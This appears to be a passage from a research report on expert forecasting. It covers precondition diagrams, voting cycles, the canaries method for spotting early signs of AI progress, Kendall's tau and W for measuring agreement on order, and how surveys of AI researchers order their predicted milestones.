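| A must precede C, but A needn't precede D | C needn't precede D, because otherwise A would have to as well |
| A must precede C, but D needn't precede C | D needn't precede A, because otherwise it would have to precede C as well |

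A "yes" in one direction also means "no" in the other. Asking about all ten pairs of bus events in both directions would take 20 questions, but nine are enough if the software asks them in a good order. It first asks about the four requirements, then whether A must precede D, B must precede D, D must precede C, A must precede B, and B must precede A. The software then leaves out any arrow that the others already imply, such as the one from A to E, so the finished diagram has four arrows.

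The savings matter more with longer lists. City University's program could handle 50 items, which would otherwise require 2,450 questions. Even so, when groups mapped how items affected one another, an average of six people took just over four hours to work through 25 items. By Janes's rough formula, each extra person added about 18 minutes and each extra item added about four minutes.

Janes mostly used the method for organisations' objectives and priorities, although eight senior police officers on a course used it to order 35 steps towards a new policing scheme. Project managers have tools for sequencing tasks, such as the critical path method, but these need an estimate of how long each task takes. A group of forecasters can use Warfield's method without agreeing on any dates.

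The inferences that save time can also spread a mistake. Suppose a group of seven votes 4–3 that the trial must precede the insurance deal. The computer infers that A and B must also precede D, so the group never votes on those pairs. One person's vote has settled three pairs and cut the eight sequences to two. Organisers can guard against this by recording how close each vote was and asking directly about a few of the inferred pairs. The University of Udine's *Interpretive Structural Modeling (ISM)* describes a version in which each member judges every pair, and each pair's score shows the percentage who chose each order. This takes longer but shows which answers were close.

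Sometimes a group says that two events each require the other. For example, electric cars need chargers, and chargers need customers. Warfield's method puts such events in a box together, which makes sense if the arrows mean "contributes to" but not if they mean "must come before". The loop usually arises because the group has treated a gradual development as a single event. The group can solve the problem by splitting that development into stages, so that a few chargers come first, then some cars, then a dense network of chargers.

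### When either of two developments is enough

Suppose the government could promise to pay for accidents itself (F). The bus service (E) would then need either the insurance deal (D) or the government's promise, so neither would be a precondition on its own. A diagram with arrows from both D and F to E would wrongly show that the service needs both, and one without those arrows would wrongly show that it needs neither.

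The mistake can make a large difference to a forecast. Say D and F each have a 50 percent chance of happening by 2032, and neither affects the other. The chance that the city has what it needs by then is

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it needs both

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75 if either is enough

The dates change as well. If the government makes its promise in 2030 and the insurer agrees in 2034, a city that needs both must wait until 2034, while a city that needs only one can go ahead in 2030.

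A single partial order can't represent "either D or F", so the writer can either draw one diagram for each route or add a box labelled "somebody agrees to cover accidents" and mark the two arrows into it as alternatives. The routes may also lead to different futures. For example, a government that pays for accidents might insist on a low speed limit, which would make the choice between D and F a branching point too.

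Experts may disagree about whether an event is a necessary precondition only because one of them has thought of an alternative. Organisers should therefore ask each expert privately to name another way of reaching the same result for every supposed precondition.

### When majority votes form a circle

The experts agreed that the track tests (A), the new law (B) and the insurance deal (D) could come in any order. A writer might still want to know which order they expect. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

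| Expert | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: track tests | B: new law | D: insurance |
| 2 | B: new law | D: insurance | A: track tests |
| 3 | D: insurance | A: track tests | B: new law |

Experts 1 and 3 expect the tests before the law, experts 1 and 2 expect the law before the insurance, and experts 2 and 3 expect the insurance before the tests. Each pair has a 2–1 majority, but the three majorities form a loop, so the group has no consistent order even though each expert gave one. The French mathematician Condorcet described the same problem in elections in the 18th century.

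Software that assumes transitivity would hide the circle. If the experts vote on A and B and then on B and D, the software places A before D without a vote on that pair, although two of the three experts think D comes before A. Starting with a different pair produces a different order.

The problem can arise even with one expert. An expert who thinks the three sequences in the table are equally likely gives a two-thirds chance to each of A coming before B, B before D, and D before A. So "probably comes before" isn't a transitive relation, and groups shouldn't use it for interpretive structural modelling. Janes warns that a model built on a non-transitive relation "may well be meaningless".

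When a circle appears, the organisers should first ask for reasons, in case somebody has a requirement in mind. Expert 1 might say that no insurer will cover a vehicle that is illegal on public roads. The group can check this with an insurer. If it is true, expert 3 has to move the insurance deal after the law. If expert 3's new order is A, B, D, the circle disappears and that becomes the majority order.

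If all three experts are only guessing, the organisers should report the order as open. They could ignore the smallest majority if the majorities differed in size, but here all three are 2–1. Sorting the events by median date would always produce a sequence, because dates can't form a cycle, but it would hide the experts' disagreement from readers.

Combining whole maps of causes is harder still, because experts can also disagree about which events affect each other at all. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) finds serious limitations in combining the experts' probabilities and working out the causes from the result. It also proves that no method of combining the causal judgments directly can meet all of a set of reasonable-looking conditions. Organisers therefore have to drop at least one of these conditions. For example, they could ask the group to agree on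 a single map through discussion instead of counting votes on each arrow.

### Looking for canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) argue in *Artificial Canaries* that surveys asking experts for dates can't explain why the experts disagree or what would change their minds. They propose using maps of preconditions to find early warnings of major changes in AI, much as coal miners used canaries because the birds reacted to bad air before people did.

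Their method has three steps. First, researchers choose an event and ask experts what is preventing it. Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts only about what they know. A machine learning researcher may have no special insight into the path to human-level AI, but can describe the limitations of the methods they use every day. A psychologist can describe human abilities that machines lack. The researchers turn each limitation into a milestone, and can then use a larger survey to check which milestones other experts accept.

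In the second step, experts draw arrows between the milestones. They can each draw a map and then discuss how to combine the maps, or they can draw one together and settle disagreements by majority vote. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The researchers may choose a stricter meaning, for example that B is impossible without A.

Third, the experts pick out the canaries, which are milestones with many arrows leading out of them or bottlenecks that later milestones can't bypass. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest a low threshold for choosing canaries because they would rather accept a few false alarms than miss a real warning.

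The paper gives two illustrations, neither of which is a full trial. The first, on using AI to manipulate voters, is hypothetical and has no participants, list of milestones or map. The researchers would start by interviewing people who run online political campaigns or fake accounts, and might learn that voters stop talking to accounts they recognise as bots. A workshop of language-software experts, linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the improvements that would make bots more convincing. The paper suggests that one canary this might produce is sentiment analysis, software's ability to detect feelings in text.

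The second illustration is about AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically useful work. It draws on real interviews that Cremer conducted for an earlier study. She asked 25 experts in fields including computer science, cognitive science and neuroscience what prevented the machine learning methods of the time from reaching that level. The paper lists 34 milestones based on their answers, from grammar and common sense to conscious perception. But Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, and they call the map "far from definitive". It is therefore unknown whether the experts agreed about the order.

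They found three possible canaries:

| Canary | What it means | What they thought it would help unlock |
|---|---|---|
| Representations that allow variable binding and disentanglement | Separating an input into abstract parts and attaching reusable symbols to them | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, forming concepts, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Storing knowledge, and finding and reusing it in new tasks | Continual learning, learning from changing data, reinterpreting old data, analogies, coping with environments where feedback is slow |
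| Positing unobservables | Using ideas that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention | Reasoning about causes |

The number of arrows leading out of a milestone depends partly on how finely the list divides the milestones. Flexible memory has five, but two of them, to continual learning and to learning from changing data, share a single explanation. If the list had combined those two milestones, flexible memory would have had four arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that many of the milestones overlap.

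AI systems have since passed several of the 34 milestones. They write grammatical prose, answer questions about long texts and pictures, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Ordinary chatbots hold long, fluent conversations, so the language barrier in the voter example has largely gone too, but this isn't evidence that bots now change election results.

The canaries themselves are harder to assess. According to the map, variable binding should have come before grammar and mathematical reasoning, but those abilities arrived through large general-purpose models without a recognised breakthrough in variable binding first. The models may have learned variable binding during training, in which case the map's order was right, or they may work without it, in which case the order was wrong. Either way, someone watching for a breakthrough in variable binding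 would have had little warning of the later abilities.

People could disagree about whether the flexible memory milestone has been reached. An AI assistant that saves notes and looks them up for a later task seems to fit the definition, but someone who had imagined a network that rewires itself as it learns could say the milestone is still ahead. Cremer and Whittlestone wrote that researchers could judge the method's accuracy only by trying it out and tracking its predictions. That would require agreeing in advance on a test for each milestone, and the paper doesn't provide any.

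More recent milestones tend to describe what AI achieves instead of how it works. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers discussed what evidence would change their minds about AI taking over AI research. Coding ability came up eight times and gains in researchers' productivity three times. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times more productive. Outsiders can measure some of these achievements without knowing how a model works. However, two participants mentioned companies keeping their best models private to gain a research advantage, in which case the public might not hear about a milestone until long after it was reached.

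Some of these milestones may also be signs of progress rather than preconditions. Even a true precondition is a useful warning only if there is time to act before the next step. Cremer and Whittlestone's map has no dates or durations, but they suggest adding these in future work.

### What does an arrow mean?

The canaries method uses a loose definition of an arrow in its second step but needs a strict one in its third. If an arrow from A to B means only that A helps, B might happen without A, so A can't be a bottleneck.

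Scenario workshops often have the same problem. In the "intuitive logics" method, participants connect the forces shaping the future with "arrows of influence" and use them to develop four scenarios. Wright's slides on the method describe a later stage in which small groups write the storylines, including the key events, their chronological order and the reasons for them. Wright has worked on the method for years, and he and Cairns admit in *Advanced Methods in Scenario Development* (2018) that it leaves "cause" undefined in practice, so without specific direction from the facilitator, participants often use the arrows loosely and simplistically.

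An arrow that shows influence without showing order does little harm in a discussion of what affects what, but it causes trouble when someone turns the diagram into a timeline. "Public trust influences bus services" can become "public trust rises, and then the buses arrive", when people might just as easily start to trust the buses after riding on them.

Researchers have proposed several remedies. Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, argue that workshops concentrate too much on what Aristotle called the efficient cause, whatever sets a change in motion. Aristotle also asked what a thing is made of, what form it takes and what it is for. For the bus service, the efficient cause might be a city council vote. The other three questions would bring up the vehicles and trained staff, the traffic rules, and the wish for cheaper transport at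 night. Many preconditions are of these other kinds, and a group looking only for triggers could miss them.

In *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016) recommend paying more attention to the past. Experts who think insurance must come before a new kind of transport could look at how cars, aircraft and driverless trains began. One clear case of a service that started without insurance would show that the requirement isn't universal. But even if insurance had always come first, that wouldn't prove it was necessary, because the order may have been due to habit or a law that has since changed.

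*Scenario planning with a sociological eye* (MacKay and Stoyanova, 2016) applies ideas from social theory to a scenario exercise about Scotland. It examines how people's choices interact with the institutions around them, and the unintended consequences. For example, a law meant to encourage road trials might prompt taxi drivers to organise against them. A diagram showing only that the law helps the trials would leave out this opposition.

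All three remedies make a workshop longer, and a group with 25 events may already need four hours. A quicker first step is to label each arrow as a logical requirement, a causal requirement, a helpful influence or an expectation, and to write down one thing that would prove it wrong. For example, the arrow from the road trial to the passenger service might be labelled a causal requirement because the council won't license an untested bus. That label would be wrong if the council accepted another city's trial.

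## How is agreement on order measured apart from agreement on dates?

Preconditions fix the order of some events, and experts have to judge the order of the rest. To find out whether experts agree more about that order than about the years, an analyst needs a score that doesn't depend on the years. Analysts usually rank the events by each expert's dates and compare the rankings.

Suppose three experts date four events on the Moon. The numbers are invented.

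| Event | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People land on the Moon again | 2028 | 2032 | 2035 |
| Somebody completes a year-long stay | 2030 | 2036 | 2045 |
| A company sells rocket fuel made from lunar ice | 2033 | 2042 | 2043 |
| Twenty people have each completed a year-long stay | 2040 | 2056 | 2075 |

Experts 1 and 3 date the last event 35 years apart, but all three experts put the landing first and the twenty stays last. They disagree about order only on whether the fuel comes before the first year-long stay.

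### Two scores for order

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, compares two rankings one pair of events at a time. If the two experts put *C* pairs in the same order and *D* pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (total number of pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed rankings. Four events make six pairs. Experts 1 and 3 order five pairs the same way and one differently, so their tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Experts 1 and 2 have a tau of 1, although expert 2's dates are between 4 and 16 years later.

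Kendall's W measures agreement across a whole panel. The analyst ranks each expert's events from earliest to latest and adds up the ranks.

| Event | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| First year-long stay | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Lunar fuel | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Twenty stays | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

If the experts had no common order, the totals would all be close to their average of 7.5. The more the experts agree, the further apart the totals are. *S* is the sum of the squared distances from the average, here 20.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 20.25 = 41. For *m* experts and *n* events, the formula, which *Strategic equity compensation* (2026) applies to a Delphi survey about paying employees in shares, is

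W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)) = (12 × 41) / (9 × 60) ≈ 0.91

W runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that everyone gave the same order. Adding a century to all of expert 3's dates would change neither tau nor W.

### What counts as a high score?

Experts who ranked events at random would still get a W of 1/*m* on average, where *m* is the number of experts. That is a third for three experts and a ninth for nine. Researchers therefore usually check how often random rankings would produce a W at least as high as the panel's. Three people ranking the four Moon events at random would reach 0.91 or more about once in 58 tries.

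Experts can agree more than chance would predict and still agree only weakly, especially when the list is long. In *Development of a multidisciplinary service-delivery framework for venous thromboembolism prevention* (2026), 15 experts rated about 50 measures for preventing blood clots in hospital patients with lung cancer. W was between 0.25 and 0.29, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries, but the study describes the agreement as limited. *Developing a readiness evaluation framework for public hospital-led digital home nursing services* (2026), a Delphi survey on home nursing in China, had scores of only 0.14 to 0.21, which passed the same test. On the scale in *Validating nonverbal cues for assessing physician empathy in telemedicine* (2025), anything below 0.3 is weak agreement, and 0.5 to 0.7 is good.

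Experts can still disagree about the order of some pairs even when W is very high. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026) asked five professional software engineers to rank eight pieces of code by how hard they were to understand. The engineers saw one another's rankings and reasons between rounds, and in the third round they debated their differences anonymously.

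| Round | W | Pairs in direct conflict, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 4 |

When W was 0.74, at least one engineer contradicted another on nearly half of the pairs, even though that score suggests firm agreement. The final rankings contain a fifth conflict that was omitted from the count. Two engineers found the fourth piece of code easier than the fifth, two found it harder, and one called them equal. The engineers agreed about the easiest and hardest pieces and disagreed mostly about the middle. A scenario writer with a similar result would need the list of disputed pairs as well as the score, because one of those pairs might be the turning point of the story.

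These surveys ranked items by importance or difficulty, not by date, so they show how W behaves but not how well experts agree on the order of future events.

### Fast and slow clocks

In the Moon example, the gaps between expert 1's dates are 2, 3 and 7 years. Expert 2's gaps are exactly twice as long, at 4, 6 and 14 years, and expert 2's timeline also starts a little later. The two might expect the same sequence of events and differ only about when it will start and how fast it will unfold.

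Say that *x* is an event's position in a shared story, and that each expert turns it into a date with a starting point *a* and a pace *b*:

date = *a* + *b* × *x*

The gap between any two of the expert's dates is then *b* times the gap in the story. The starting point cancels out, and the order can't change as long as *b* is positive. Experts with different values of *a* and *b* could disagree by decades about every date and still have a W of 1. This pattern arises easily because it requires only that something general, such as how much money governments will spend on space, affects all of an expert's dates in the same direction.

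In 1970, the American technology forecaster Joseph Martino examined whether panelists tended to give early or late dates across events. He used a Delphi survey by the aerospace company TRW in which panelists gave the dates by which each event would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to have happened. He measured how early or late each panelist was compared with the rest of the panel, then averaged this over all the events. Panelists did lean one way with moderate consistency, but the leanings were small. An optimist about most events was a pessimist about some, and each person's answers typically varied from event to event by at least as much as their average leaning. A general leaning can therefore explain roughly half of the disagreement at most. The rest was disagreement about particular events, which can change the order in which panelists place them.

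Martino also found that the dates for 1,500 events fitted a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late answers. Dalkey had found the same shape in first guesses at factual questions. On a lognormal curve, waits twice as long as the median are as common as waits half as long, so it makes sense to treat experts as differing by a multiple rather than by a fixed number of years. This fits the idea that experts' clocks run at different speeds but doesn't prove it, since the same expert could estimate twice the median wait for one event and half the median wait for the next.

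If each panellist stretched or shortened the whole timeline by a single factor, their dates would also differ more for later events, because doubling a 20-year wait adds more years than doubling a two-year wait. Martino found this widening in nearly every case where one panel dated a set of related events. He found no consistent pattern across different panels, or when a panel dated unrelated events. A single factor for each panellist is therefore more plausible for four steps in the same space programme than for a mixed list of inventions.

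### Why separate dates don't settle the order

Suppose an expert's median date is 2035 for lunar fuel and 2040 for a landing on Mars. The expert's probabilities for each date follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 years, so about two-thirds of the probability lies within 10 years of the median. How likely does this expert think it is that the fuel comes first?

How likely one event is to come before the other depends on the correlation between their dates as well as the two dates themselves. The correlation measures how closely a delay to one event goes with a delay to the other. It might be close to 0 if separate companies are working on the two events and share nothing, or 0.9 if both events depend on the same cheap rocket.

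On average, Mars comes 5 years after the fuel. With a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of that gap is

√(10² + 10² − 2 × ρ × 10 × 10)

The chance that the fuel comes first is the chance that the gap is above zero.

| Correlation | Standard deviation of the gap | Chance that the fuel comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 years | 64% |
| 0.5 | 10 years | 69% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 years | 87% |

An expert can therefore be fairly sure of the order of two events while being very unsure of both dates. If the two dates have a correlation of 0.9, the expert is also more certain about the gap between them than about either date. But another expert with the same two date forecasts might think that order is only slightly more likely than not.

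The same calculation works for a large panel whose members each give one date per event. If their dates are spread out in this way, 64 percent of them put the fuel first when the correlation is 0, and 87 percent do when it is 0.9. The medians and interquartile ranges are the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only those can't tell how many experts disagreed about the order. Martino's finding that general leanings explained at most about half of the disagreement would suggest a correlation of 0.5 or less, which would mean that fewer than 70 percent put the fuel first. The correlation could well be higher for closely related events than for his mixture of events.

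### Agreement that comes for free

In the Moon example, the landing, the first year-long stay and the twenty stays can happen in only one order, like the city's first and second driverless bus routes. This fixes the order of three of the six pairs, so experts can disagree only on the three that include the fuel. Experts 1 and 3 agree on two of those and disagree on one, so counting only those three lowers their tau from 0.67 to (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33.

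Organisers can unintentionally inflate the score, for example by asking when a technology will reach one city, ten cities and every city, because each extra step adds pairs of events that nobody could put in the wrong order.

Widely spaced events have a similar effect. In the fuel and Mars example, moving the Mars median from 2040 to 2065 would raise the chance that the fuel comes first to about 98 percent, even with no correlation. Agreement that a trip to Mars will come before a trip to another star is therefore little evidence of skill at sequencing.

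Gallagher, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Factors affecting hospital inpatient blood pressure measurement*, asked nine specialists to rank ten conditions for an accurate reading, such as using the right size of cuff. W was 0.53 in the first round and 0.52 in the second, below the researchers' chosen consensus threshold of 0.7. It rose to 0.97 in the third round, when the specialists no longer ranked the whole list but only chose which of two neighbouring conditions should come first or second, which third or fourth, and so on.

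The paper describes the pairs as coming from each specialist's own earlier ranking, but the average ranks it reports are possible only if everybody chose within the same five pairs. Those ranks also show that the panel split 5–4 on four of the pairs, the closest split possible among nine people. A 5–4 split on all five would still have produced a W of 0.97, because the format had already fixed almost everything that W measures. Gallagher and colleagues acknowledge that the format probably explains part of the result. A timeline with two events in each of five widely separated decades would have the same problem, because experts could order the events within each decade at random and still appear to agree almost perfectly.

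The group's median dates in the Moon example are 2032, 2036, 2042 and 2056, which gives no hint that expert 3 reversed the middle two events. Medians can even contradict most of the panel:

| | Event A | Event B | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 2030 | 2050 | A |
| Expert 2 | 2040 | 2035 | B |
| Expert 3 | 2060 | 2045 | B |
| Median | 2040 | 2045 | A |

An analyst should therefore compare the order within each expert's answers before combining anything.

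An expert who expects lunar fuel in 2050 but answers "never" for a landing on Mars has clearly put the fuel first. An expert who answers "never" to both hasn't given an order, so the analyst can treat the two events as tied. The tau-b version of Kendall's measure allows for ties, and Arvan and colleagues used it because their engineers could rate two pieces of code as equally hard. Leaving out everyone who answers "never" would be worse, since the analyst would then measure agreement only among experts who expect every event to happen. It also helps to ask those who answer "never" which event would come first if both did happen, and to record that answer separately as a conditional forecast.

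### A fair test

A fair test of whether experts agree more on order than on dates would ask the same people three kinds of question about the same events. For the fuel and Mars, they might be:

- What is the chance that the fuel comes first, that Mars comes first, and that neither ever happens?
- If both happen, how many years apart will they be?
- In what year do you expect each one?

Asking about order directly avoids having to guess the correlation. It may also produce more consistent answers. Arvan and colleagues cite evidence that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they rate each on a scale, partly because people interpret scales differently. The question about gaps is needed because experts can agree on the order of events and still disagree widely about the time between them. Expert 1 allows two years between the landing and the first year-long stay,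 while expert 3 allows ten.

Half of the panel, chosen at random, should answer the questions about order before those about dates, and the other half should do the reverse. Otherwise people may read the order off the dates they have just written down. Everybody should answer before seeing the group's results.

The organisers would remove the pairs of events whose order follows from how they defined the events, and report agreement on the rest according to how close together the dates are. Ten events make 45 pairs, which is a lot to ask about, so they might concentrate on the dozen or so whose dates look closest.

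They would also need something to compare the result with, because a W of 0.91 and a disagreement of 35 years aren't in the same units. One solution is to shuffle the dates at random among the experts, separately for each event. Each event keeps the same median and range, but the shuffle removes any tendency of an expert to give early or late dates throughout. The same person may now have the earliest date for the landing and the latest for the fuel.

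In the Moon example, the experts' real answers match the majority's order 89 percent of the time on the three open pairs, compared with an average of 74 percent after shuffling. So the spacing of the dates alone would have produced most of this agreement. The shared clock adds 15 percentage points, which could easily be luck with only three experts. A large panel that did no better than its own shuffled dates would agree on order only because of the dates. If it did much better on events only a few years apart, the experts would have a common sequence in mind that isn't visible in their separate dates.

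## Do experts agree on order more than on dates?

A direct test would ask the same experts about both dates and order. The large surveys of AI researchers asked only for dates, so they provide only indirect evidence about order, inferred from those dates. The 1964 summary "disagreement as to when" doesn't settle the question either, because experts can agree that several events will happen without agreeing on which comes first.

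*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyses forecasts from 296 people in a similar 2019 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two repeats of the 2016 survey, with 738 people in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

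The 2016 list had 32 milestones, including folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker, writing a good school history essay, writing a bestselling story, and proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish. The 2023 survey added seven more, such as wiring a new house and replicating a machine learning study. For each milestone, participants gave three points on a curve of probability rising over time. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves and took the year when the average reached 50 percent as the "group date", which is not quite the same as the median of the experts' own dates.

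The group dates reflect what people believed at the time, and AI has since reached many of the milestones earlier than those dates. Zhang and colleagues note that one program beat top poker players in 2019 and another beat the human benchmark on Atari games in 2020. In 2016, the group date for publishable theorems was about 2059. AI systems have since solved some mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which suggests that 2059 was too late. However, the milestone requires an AI to prove new theorems routinely and without help.

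### How far apart the dates are

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked some of their participants how many years it would take for each milestone to become 50 percent likely. Between 11 and 20 people answered for each of these five:

| Milestone | Earliest | Middle half of answers | Median | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry | 0 | 3–10 | 10 | 15 |
| Write simple Python code | 2 | 5.5–15 | 10 | 100 |
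| Write a college history essay | 3 | 5–20 | 10 | 50 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 3 | 10–20 | 15 | 1,000 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 8 | 10–50 | 20 | 200 |

The first three medians are identical, so they don't show which of those milestones comes first. The theorem milestone clearly comes after the laundry milestone, but the middle ranges of the other milestones overlap heavily.

Experts disagree even more about the distant future. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia predicted, as a group, that it would take 30 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who took theirs in North America predicted 74 years.

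Some of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. In 2023, half of the participants named the years by which an event would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group expected machines that outperform people at every task in 17 years, and the second group expected them in 34. Each person received the same form throughout, so it tended to shift all of that person's dates in the same direction. The form of the question can therefore double the forecast time to an event even when beliefs about AI are the same, but it should have less effect on the order of events.

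### Four jobs in three regions

The best support for the claim comes from a short series of related questions. In 2016, Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do four particular jobs, and when they could do all jobs. These are the group dates, in years from 2016, by where people had taken their first degree:

| Machines can replace | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 13.2 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
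| Shop assistants | 18.8 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Surgeons | 46.4 | 41.0 | 31.4 |
| AI researchers | 80.0 | 123.6 | 109.0 |
| All workers | 130.8 | 168.6 | 104.2 |

The European and North American groups give the same order, although their dates differ by 44 years for AI researchers and by 38 for all workers. The Asian group differs on two of the ten pairs. It puts shop assistants ahead of truck drivers by about ten weeks, which is practically a tie. It also puts all workers ahead of AI researchers, which is impossible, because AI researchers are workers. If everyone had answered both questions consistently, averaging their curves couldn't produce that result. Some people must have contradicted themselves, or the two averages must have included different people, or the fitted curves must have distorted the answers.

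This is a fairly easy test because all workers must come last by definition and the dates for most of the jobs are decades apart. Truck drivers and shop assistants are the only pair with close dates, and the only pair whose order varies. Their order also seems to have changed over time. In 2016 the overall group dates were 2027 for truck drivers and 2031 for shop assistants, but the 2023 chart, which appears to list events from earliest to latest, has shop assistants first.

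The same series of questions shows how dates can move without much effect on order. Among people who received the first form of the question, waits generally became shorter between 2022 and 2023:

| Machines can replace | Average wait shortened by |
|---|---|
| Truck drivers | almost nothing |
| Shop assistants | 3.5 years |
| Surgeons | 6 years |
| AI researchers | 22 years |
| A job the participant thought would be among the last | 32 years |
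| All workers | 38 years |

These averages leave out the most extreme answers. The dates of more distant events moved more, as would happen if people had come to expect the whole series to run faster. The figures are rough, though. For AI researchers, the change could plausibly be anything from 9 to 35 years.

### Pairs of milestones over time

The mixed list of milestones is a harder test because its items are largely unrelated, such as a robot that folds laundry and a program that writes essays. Eighteen milestones appear in both the 2016 and 2019 surveys, which makes 153 pairs. By the dates Zhang and colleagues published, 117 of those pairs (76 percent) were in the same order both times, and Kendall's tau is about 0.53.

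Whether a pair kept its order depended mainly on how far apart the two milestones had been in 2016.

| Gap between the 2016 dates | Pairs | In the same order in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| 5 to 10 years | 36 | 30 (83%) |
| 10 years or more | 75 | 68 (91%) |

For milestones less than five years apart, the 2016 order predicted the 2019 order no better than a coin toss. For those at least ten years apart, it predicted the order well, even though many dates had changed a lot. For example, the date for a bestselling novel moved 25 years earlier.

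Some of the reversals reflect new developments. Playing Atari games ranked eleventh in 2016 and second in 2019. The 2019 participants answered a few months before DeepMind announced that its program had reached this milestone. Atari and one other milestone, sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups, account for 16 of the 36 reversals. The questions also changed. In 2016 participants estimated when a milestone would become feasible for a well-funded laboratory, and in 2019 they estimated when somebody would achieve it and make it public. Zhang and colleagues also reworded a few milestones, such as the history essay, which they changed from school to college level.

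Other reversals come from how the individual forecasts are combined. Zhang and colleagues summarised each person's curve with two numbers and took the median of each, whereas the 2016 team had averaged the probabilities. They published results from both methods for the same 2016 answers. Their method dates sorting unfamiliar objects to late 2034 and ranks it twelfth, while the older method dates it to 2023 and ranks it third. Changing the method reverses the order of 31 of the 153 pairs, almost as many as changed between 2016 and 2019.

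When the older method is used for both years, the order looks more stable. Only 21 pairs reverse and a few others tie, and every pair that was at least four years apart in 2016 keeps its order.

Two groups answering at the same time also disagree about order, so the reversals shouldn't all be attributed to changes of mind. In 2019, some participants gave years for the milestones and others gave probabilities. Ranking 22 milestones by the first group's median years and by the second group's median probabilities of success within ten years gives the same order for 164 of 199 pairs, or 82 percent, leaving out ties. That isn't much higher than the 76 percent agreement between 2016 and 2019. Each median comes from only 11 to 26 people, so a few unusual answers can easily swap two neighbouring milestones.

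The pattern is similar over a longer period. If the 2023 chart runs in date order, 360 of the 496 pairs (73 percent) among the original 32 milestones were in the same order as in 2016. Of the 104 pairs that had been at least ten years apart, 95 kept their order. All nine exceptions involve either the bestselling story or the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students. Researchers had expected both to take more than 30 years, but by 2023 they expected them within ten. Experts can therefore reverse the expected order of even widely separated events when one branch of a technology suddenly advances.

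### One clock or many?

Experts would agree on order but not on dates if they all pictured the same sequence unfolding at different speeds. Changes in whole groups' forecasts show some sign of this. From 2022 to 2023, a year in which ChatGPT came out, the forecast wait for machines to outperform people at every task fell from 37 years to 24, and the forecast wait for the automation of all jobs fell from about 142 years to 93. Both waits shrank by about 35 percent, although different people answered the two questions.

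But experts who expect human-level AI later don't seem to expect other milestones proportionally later. If they did, someone who expected human-level AI in 60 years instead of 30 would also expect to wait about twice as long for a laundry robot. Zhang and colleagues found no significant connection between people's dates for human-level AI and their dates for milestones, using 782 milestone forecasts from 266 people. Their estimate implies that people who expect to wait twice as long for human-level AI expect to wait only about 5 percent longer for a given milestone, or about 30 percent longer at the upper end of the margin of error.

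Most of these people spent little time on each date, and careless answers could hide a real connection. Even so, the result is a serious problem for the idea of a shared sequence. It suggests that an expert who is optimistic about human-level AI may be average or pessimistic about novels and laundry, so experts would often put the events in different orders. Martino's 1970 finding that general optimism explained at most about half of the disagreement had already suggested this.

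A surprising new product can give a whole group of experts a reason to move their dates earlier at once, even if the same people aren't consistently early or late about everything. Not every date moved earlier, though. Of the 32 milestones in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later.

### An order that cannot happen

The clearest evidence against inferring the order of events from a group's date estimates comes from two questions that should have had nearly the same answer. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

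| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is a set of tasks, or perhaps one complicated task, so machines that are better at every task should be able to do every job. Taken literally, the 2023 dates imply almost seventy years when machines do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, but can't replace surgeons.

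Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that reaching the later milestone requires companies to use the machines as well as build them. But the survey told participants to "think feasibility, not adoption" in both questions. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap but offer a few possibilities. Before the question about all jobs, participants had to estimate when four specific jobs would be automated and name a job that would be among the last, which may have made them think of hard cases. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also think of jobs and tasks as less closely connected than the definitions imply.

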